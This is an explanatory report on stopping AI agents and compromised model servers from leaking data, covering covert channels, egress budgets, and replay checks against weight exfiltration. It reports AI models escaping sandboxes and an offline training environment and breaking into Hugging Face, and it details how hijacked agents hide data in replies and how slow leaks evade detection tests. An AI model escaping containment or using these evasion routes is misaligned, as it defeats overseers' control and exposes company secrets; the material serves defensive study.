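Those results are better than a company should expect. The researchers had corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing it fail on the same tests. Each scan also ran within seconds of an agent starting, whereas in normal use the detector scans once an hour. Several AI providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector identifies them from the computer's temporary record of recently used domain names, whose entries last one to five minutes. If an agent connects once and keeps the connection open, the provider's domain name will usually have dropped out of that record by the next scan. With another agent, which connected only now and then, about one scan in three succeeded.

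Canale and Soulis also report that the detector misses agents that run only briefly, run inside a virtual machine, or reach a model through an intermediary it doesn't recognise. When it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the employee a notice but blocks nothing. The notice may help with staff who didn't know the policy, but it wouldn't stop a program like SesameOp. Default-deny egress covers some of what the detector misses, because an unrecognised intermediary is not on the allowlist. Neither control covers an employee's own computer on a home network, where the supplier database would have to refuse the connection.

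### Removing the exit

If a task doesn't need an outside destination, the company can block all outside connections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that training for its most capable models now runs with no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster of machines. OpenAI made this change after models it was testing in July 2026 escaped from a sandbox through a software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

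The models still have to learn to use the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the substitute, an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can search and browse without contacting a real site.

Small, easily overlooked outside connections proved hard to remove. After July, OpenAI kept a few to services that measure performance, keep logs and check identities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Teams of AI agents that OpenAI set to attack its defences found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services. On 20 September, OpenAI paused frontier training because a model had escaped its offline environment through an error in the system that looks up internet addresses, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue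 AI Incidents* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI strengthened the barriers.

The attacking agents also found ways to escape virtual machines and a way to signal to one another through the timing of a processor's memory. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI doesn't rely on isolation alone, and its strongest models continue to test the barriers.

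The company with the accounts agent could run its fraud check on a separate agent that has no way to send data outside. The check needs all 50,000 records but no outside contact. The separate agent would use a model on the company's own machines, have no email tool or internet connection, and report the matching bank accounts to an employee. An instruction planted in a supplier's record might distort that report, but the agent could not send the records outside the company. The agent that answers invoices must still send replies, and it could leak anything it has read in their wording.

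## How much can leave hidden inside permitted output?

A hijacked agent can hide confidential data in a reply that reads like any other, so the address passes the allowlist and a content scanner finds nothing to block. No defence can reduce this leak to zero while the accounts agent still answers suppliers. A company can only limit how much data leaves this way, and whether the limit is low enough depends on the size of the data the attacker wants.

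### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to its owner while it does its work. If the program does its job badly, the customer can complain and point to the wrong output as evidence, but there is usually no sign of a leak.

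Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical. A fully isolated program could not call any other program, including the operating system, which it needs to read files and obtain memory. Even the way a program uses a shared computer can reveal information, because other programs can detect when the machine slows down.

The owner also has to receive a bill, and the program could hide data in it. Lampson estimated that a standard form of bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To remove the rest, the customer would have to decide the bill's contents. Lampson compared this to a purchase order, where the customer works out the price from published rates and the owner can refuse the job.

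Lampson used "covert channel" only for things "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on a computer. He treated the bill for a computing service as a legitimate channel that could be misused. Writers on AI agents now often use the term for both kinds of channel.

The accounts agent's reply resembles the bill. If the agent can send only the four prewritten replies, the company controls nearly everything the supplier receives, much as Lampson suggested, but its choice of reply can still carry two bits. An eight-digit bank account number contains about 27 bits, so a hijacked agent that knew one could pass it to a dishonest supplier over 14 invoices.

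Reducing the four replies to one would not close the channel completely, because the agent could still choose whether and when to send that reply. Only full noninterference would close the channel, and it would make the agent nearly useless.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show how hard it is for even two programs to work without replies. In their example, an ordinary personnel program tells a confidential payroll program to pay an employee, then resets the employee's weekly hours. If the payroll program confirms each payment, it can signal confidential data by varying the delay before it confirms. A filter can prevent this by sending an immediate, meaningless response instead. But then the personnel program can't tell whether its message arrived, and may reset the hours of someone who was never paid.

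Lampson suggested that customers willing to accept some leakage could limit the capacity of the covert channels, which would be cheaper than closing them.

### Judging a channel by its speed

The US Defense Department turned this idea into a standard. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of its 1985 criteria for secure computers, judged channels by their capacity in bits per second. It considered more than 100 bits per second too high for a computer to be called secure, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepted less than 1 bit per second in most settings. It also called for systems to be able to record, where possible, the use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second.

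These limits had little evidence behind them. National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) acknowledged that they didn't follow from any specific policy, and argued that the right limit depends on what the computer holds. It gave two examples:

- A computer processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images, each of about 2.1 million bits. A covert channel running at 10,000 bits per second would take around 200 seconds to leak one image. After an hour, the thief would have less than 0.2% of the collection, and investigators would probably notice a channel that ran for so long. The guide considered the threat negligible.
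- Another computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that remain valid for eight hours. A channel running at only 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes. To make the leak take longer than the key's lifetime, the guide suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

The tolerable speed in the first example is five million times that in the second.

Engineers can slow a covert channel by adding delays or random noise, but honest users may have to wait too. One method hides the exact time from programs so that they can't signal by timing, and the guide reports that it slowed a computer by only 5% to 6%. Other methods cause much more delay. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which an update goes through only if all 15 users approve it, so a user can signal by refusing. Random refusals would obscure the signal. By their formula, an honest update would need about five attempts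 on average if each user refused 10% of the time, and about 210 if each refused 30% of the time.

Recording what a covert channel carries doesn't help much either. The guide points out that the sender can encrypt the data first, so an investigator may learn that somebody used the channel but not what they took.

### Why short secrets need a different test

Capacity is a long-run average, so it can mislead readers about how safe a short secret is. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a channel that slows with each use. The first bit takes one second, the next takes two, then four, then eight. Because the delay keeps doubling, the capacity is zero, yet a thief could send a four-bit message in 15 seconds.

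They proposed adding a "small message criterion". A system's designers would state how long a message they are worried about, how quickly it could leave and how accurately it would have to arrive. Accuracy matters because a thief may not need every bit. Someone missing 20 bits of a key can try all of the about one million possibilities.

A company could apply the same test to the accounts agent. It would ask how many replies one supplier would need to collect an account number, and whether anybody would notice before then, rather than how many bits the agent's replies can carry in a year.

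### Limiting an agent's hidden messages

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes software that tries to enforce a limit of this kind on AI agents. It sits between the agent and the outside world and processes every message the agent sends. Metere assumes that an attacker has already hijacked the agent and knows how the monitor works, but can't change the monitor. He aims to limit leaks rather than stop every bit, because an agent can always reveal one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

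The monitor first puts the text into a standard form, which removes differences that a computer can detect but a reader can't see, without changing what the message says. Later stages can replace the agent's wording with standard wording, or have a separate language model rephrase the whole message. Other stages limit how often the agent sends messages and control when they leave.

The monitor also keeps a budget for each destination. It estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry and subtracts them from the destination's allowance, which refills at a fixed rate. If the allowance can hold at most *C* bits and refills at *r* bits a day, the hidden data charged to one destination over *t* days can't exceed

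*C* + *r* × *t*.

If the allowance is 10 bits and refills at one bit a day, a supplier would have to wait 17 days to collect a 27-bit account number. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

The budget depends on the monitor's estimate, so if the monitor fails to detect data hidden in a message, it subtracts too little. Rewriting has a similar limit because it has to preserve the message's meaning. If a hijacked agent signals by telling the supplier that payment will arrive on Thursday rather than Friday, a good paraphrase will keep the day, and so the signal.

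To measure what remains, Metere built 15 working test programs that hide data in text, images or sound, and tried to recover the data after the monitor had processed it. The measure is mutual information, which is how much the recovered bits reveal about the original ones:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

Here *H*(*X*) is the receiver's uncertainty about the hidden data before seeing the output, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If the receiver does no better than guessing, the result is zero. Metere also corrects for lucky guesses in a small sample, which could otherwise make a channel that carries no data appear to carry some.

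Metere reports that the monitor reduced the measured capacity to zero on every channel it could destroy. It could only limit the remaining channel, which uses the overall brightness of images, because removing it would have ruined the images. A result of zero means only that these test programs failed, and a different program might still succeed. Metere works at a company called Enclawed, and the monitor includes a licence check, so the company probably has a commercial interest in the result.

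For images and sound, the monitor checks each file for a digital signature from a program the company has approved, such as its chart generator. It relies on signatures because no classifier can reliably distinguish ordinary audio from data disguised as audio. Signed files pass unchanged, and the monitor degrades the rest to destroy hidden data. An attacker who steals an approved program's signing key can therefore get files through unchanged.

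Metere recommends enforcing only the harmless clean-up at first and running the stages that alter wording in a mode that just records what they would do, so the full protection may not be active from the start. The rephrasing stage also lets a message through unchanged if its language model is unavailable. The accounts agent could avoid most of this processing by using fixed replies, which leave much less wording to clean up. The monitor is more useful for an agent that has to write freely.

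### Bandwidth limits on a model server

An intruder who controls a model server could hide data in the answers to all its users, and would have more to steal than one agent's data. The weights of a large model may take up 1 TB, which is 10,000 times the size of the supplier table, while an ordinary answer is a few kilobytes of text.

Anthropic began to use this difference in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Its more than 100 security controls included preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored. Security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for an attacker to steal the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its systems. It didn't give the limits in its announcement.

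Suppose a provider capped outgoing traffic at 100 GB a day. A thief using the full allowance would need 10 days to send 1 TB of weights, which would give the security team time to notice. The 100 MB supplier table would take about 86 seconds, and a 256-bit encryption key, which is 32 bytes, would leave almost instantly.

The limit also has to leave room for users' answers. If a popular service sends out 1 TB of answers a day, a lower limit would interrupt the service. A thief who could replace all those answers with pieces of the weights would finish stealing them in a day. The thief would be easy to catch because users would receive nonsense, but a limit on volume can't detect data hidden in answers that still make sense.

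### Checking answers by replaying them

The way a language model produces text makes hidden data easier to detect. For each position in an answer, the model calculates how likely every token is. A sampling program then chooses one using pseudorandom numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model again with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer. An intruder has to change some tokens to hide data, and a second run on a trusted computer can reveal the changes.

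*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, turns this into a defence:

1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can secretly alter.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the exchanges at random.
3. The trusted server runs each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and checks whether the seed could have led to each token.
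4. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

Checking an answer takes less server time than generating it, because a server has to generate tokens one at a time but can check them all together, typically with three to ten times the throughput. Mathematical proofs that a model ran correctly would give a stronger guarantee, but for models the size of Llama 2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

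The trusted server doesn't need to check every message. In one of the paper's examples, a service sends 1 TB of text a day in messages averaging 2 kB, or about 500 million messages. If 1% of these carried stolen data, a random check of 0.02% of all messages would be expected to include 1,000 that did. The selection has to stay secret, since an intruder who could predict it would hide data only in messages that wouldn't be checked.

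However, honest runs don't always match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations can change with the number of users, so the results can differ slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the sampling program chooses. In the researchers' experiments, about 2% of tokens were uncertain in this way.

The trusted server has to accept any token that an honest run could plausibly have produced, and the intruder can use that freedom to hide data. If the server would accept *Aₜ* different tokens at position *t*, the whole answer can carry at most

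log₂ *A*₁ + log₂ *A*₂ + … + log₂ *Aₙ* bits.

A token position in the output can hide at most one bit if two tokens are acceptable there, and none if only one is. If 2% of positions had two acceptable tokens and the rest had only one, a 500-token answer could hide up to 10 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models on 500 prompts taken from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, the check reduced the information that could leave undetected to less than 0.5%. Replay and a bandwidth limit work together here. If a service sends out *B* bytes a day and a share *f* of that can carry hidden data, stealing *D* bytes takes at least

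*D* / (*f* × *B*) days.

With 1 TB of traffic a day, the time needed to exfiltrate 1 TB of weights rises from about one day to more than 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the weights may lose much of their value in that time, as newer models replace the stolen one.

The paper gives two figures for how often the check wrongly flags an honest token. The false-positive rate is below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the introduction. The higher rate would produce about five false flags in a 500-token answer, and the lower rate would produce one in every 20 such answers. Either rate could be too high for a service with millions of users if each flag set off an alarm.

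The 200-day figure also depends on the trusted server and the log being secure, and on the intruder having no way to send data except in answers. The guarantee does not cover signals in the timing of answers, for example. An intruder who is willing to be caught can also ignore the limit and send data faster, perhaps from thousands of servers at once. The check would then detect the theft, but somebody would still have to stop it in time.

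Replay offers no protection against prompt injection. If a planted instruction makes the accounts agent reveal a supplier's details, the model has worked normally on a malicious prompt. The trusted server will produce the same reply from the same prompt, so the replies will match and nothing will be flagged.

Anthropic has begun testing the approach on its own services. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on 19 October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether answers given to real users came from a particular set of weights. While developing the prototype, Anthropic started digitally signing all token traffic between its internal systems, which had already caught one rare, harmless fault. It also planned to run models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. The update doesn't include an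 estimate of how much hidden data the prototype would miss.

### False alarms and slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues' method scores individual tokens, but each company must decide how many suspicious tokens should set off an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) propose a way to decide this in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.

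They found that at least one token differed between the original run and the replay in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. A single mismatch is therefore poor evidence of theft. A mismatch is more suspicious if the expected token should have been selected by a wide margin, because rounding is then unlikely to explain it.

The new test works like a series of bets against the claim that the server is honest. It starts with one unit of evidence, *M*, and updates it after each answer:

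new *M* = *M* × (1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)).

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and *λ* is the size of the bet, set before the answer is checked. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues run seven versions of the test, each requiring a different margin, and average their evidence.

The test raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 200. If the server is honest, the evidence shouldn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. There is a further 1 in 200 chance that the estimates of *q* were too low, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to estimate *q*, so an attacker who can choose unusual prompts might break it.

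The researchers tried the test against two simulated intruders. The simpler one couldn't see the random numbers used for sampling, so it couldn't tell which changes would look suspicious. The stronger one could, and changed tokens only where an honest run might plausibly have done the same. Each result in the table comes from 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers:

| Model | Simpler attack: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attack: highest rate tested, in bits per token | Stronger attack at that rate: streams detected |
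|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.0357 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.0474 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.0304 | 0% |

The test detected the simpler attack in every stream and never raised a false alarm. Against the stronger attack, the results depended on the model. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B produce more suspicious-looking mismatches in normal operation, which makes an intruder harder to detect. Both activate only part of the model for each token, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute the difference to this design.

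The stronger intruder could also avoid detection by sending data more slowly. On Qwen3-32B, the test detected every stream at 0.0258 bits per token, but only 5.6% at 0.0103.

For comparison, the researchers applied the earlier method's token scores and raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This rule missed the simpler attack every time and raised a false alarm in every matching honest stream. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who never proposed raising an alarm after one token. The result also doesn't contradict their limit on how much can leak, which concerns the choices left to an undetected intruder.

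The false alarms are unsurprising even at 0.01%, the lower of the two error rates in the earlier paper. The mismatch counts for Qwen3-30B-A3B imply an average of about 280 tokens per answer, or 70,000 in a stream of 250 answers. At that error rate, the rule would wrongly flag about seven tokens per stream. A company needs a way to combine weak evidence from many answers, as the new test does, before it can use replay as an alarm.

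### A key compared with a whole model

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stronger attack leaked 0.0304 bits per token without being detected. Dividing the size of a secret by that rate gives the number of tokens needed to send it. The times below assume a single conversation in which the model writes 50 tokens per second. They are simple arithmetic from the measured rate and don't appear in the paper:

| Data | Size | Tokens needed | Time in one conversation |
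|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 8,400 | Under 3 minutes |
| One supplier's record | 2 kB | 530,000 | About 3 hours |
| Supplier table | 100 MB | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | About 17 years |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | About 167,000 years |

At 280 tokens per answer, the key would leave in about 30 answers, well within the 250 answers in which the researchers' test failed to detect the attack. The result for the weights is much less certain, because nobody has tested whether the attack would stay hidden over hundreds of billions of answers.

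An intruder on a busy server could also use many conversations at once. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, at an average of four bytes per token, produces about 250 billion tokens daily. An intruder who hid data in all of them at the same rate would need almost three years to send 1 TB of weights. Compressing the weights first would shorten this, as would a model that could hide more data per token undetected. But the theft would still be slow enough for rate limits and monitoring to give bulk data substantial protection.

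They give a key very little protection. At 50 tokens per second, the attack carries about 1.5 bits per second, slightly more than the 1 bit per second the Defense Department considered acceptable in 1985. Even at that lower rate, a 256-bit key would leave in just over four minutes. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise say that the low rates they failed to detect could meaningfully slow the theft of weights but would not prevent the theft of small secrets.

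Making the key expire helps only if it expires before an intruder can send it out and use it. In one conversation, a key that lasted 60 seconds would expire after the intruder had sent about 91 of its 256 bits. Using 10 conversations at once, the intruder could send the whole key in 17 seconds. The key's lifetime therefore has to be short compared with the time needed to send it through all the server's output combined, which may be less than a second on a busy server.

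Keeping keys in a broker on another machine is safer than keeping them on the model server. A key that has to be on the server should be short-lived and work only from there.

Some small secrets can't expire. A supplier's bank account number may stay the same for years, and its 27 bits would leak out in about 18 seconds. The company can't rely on a bandwidth limit or a replay check to stop that, so it has to restrict which account numbers reach the model.
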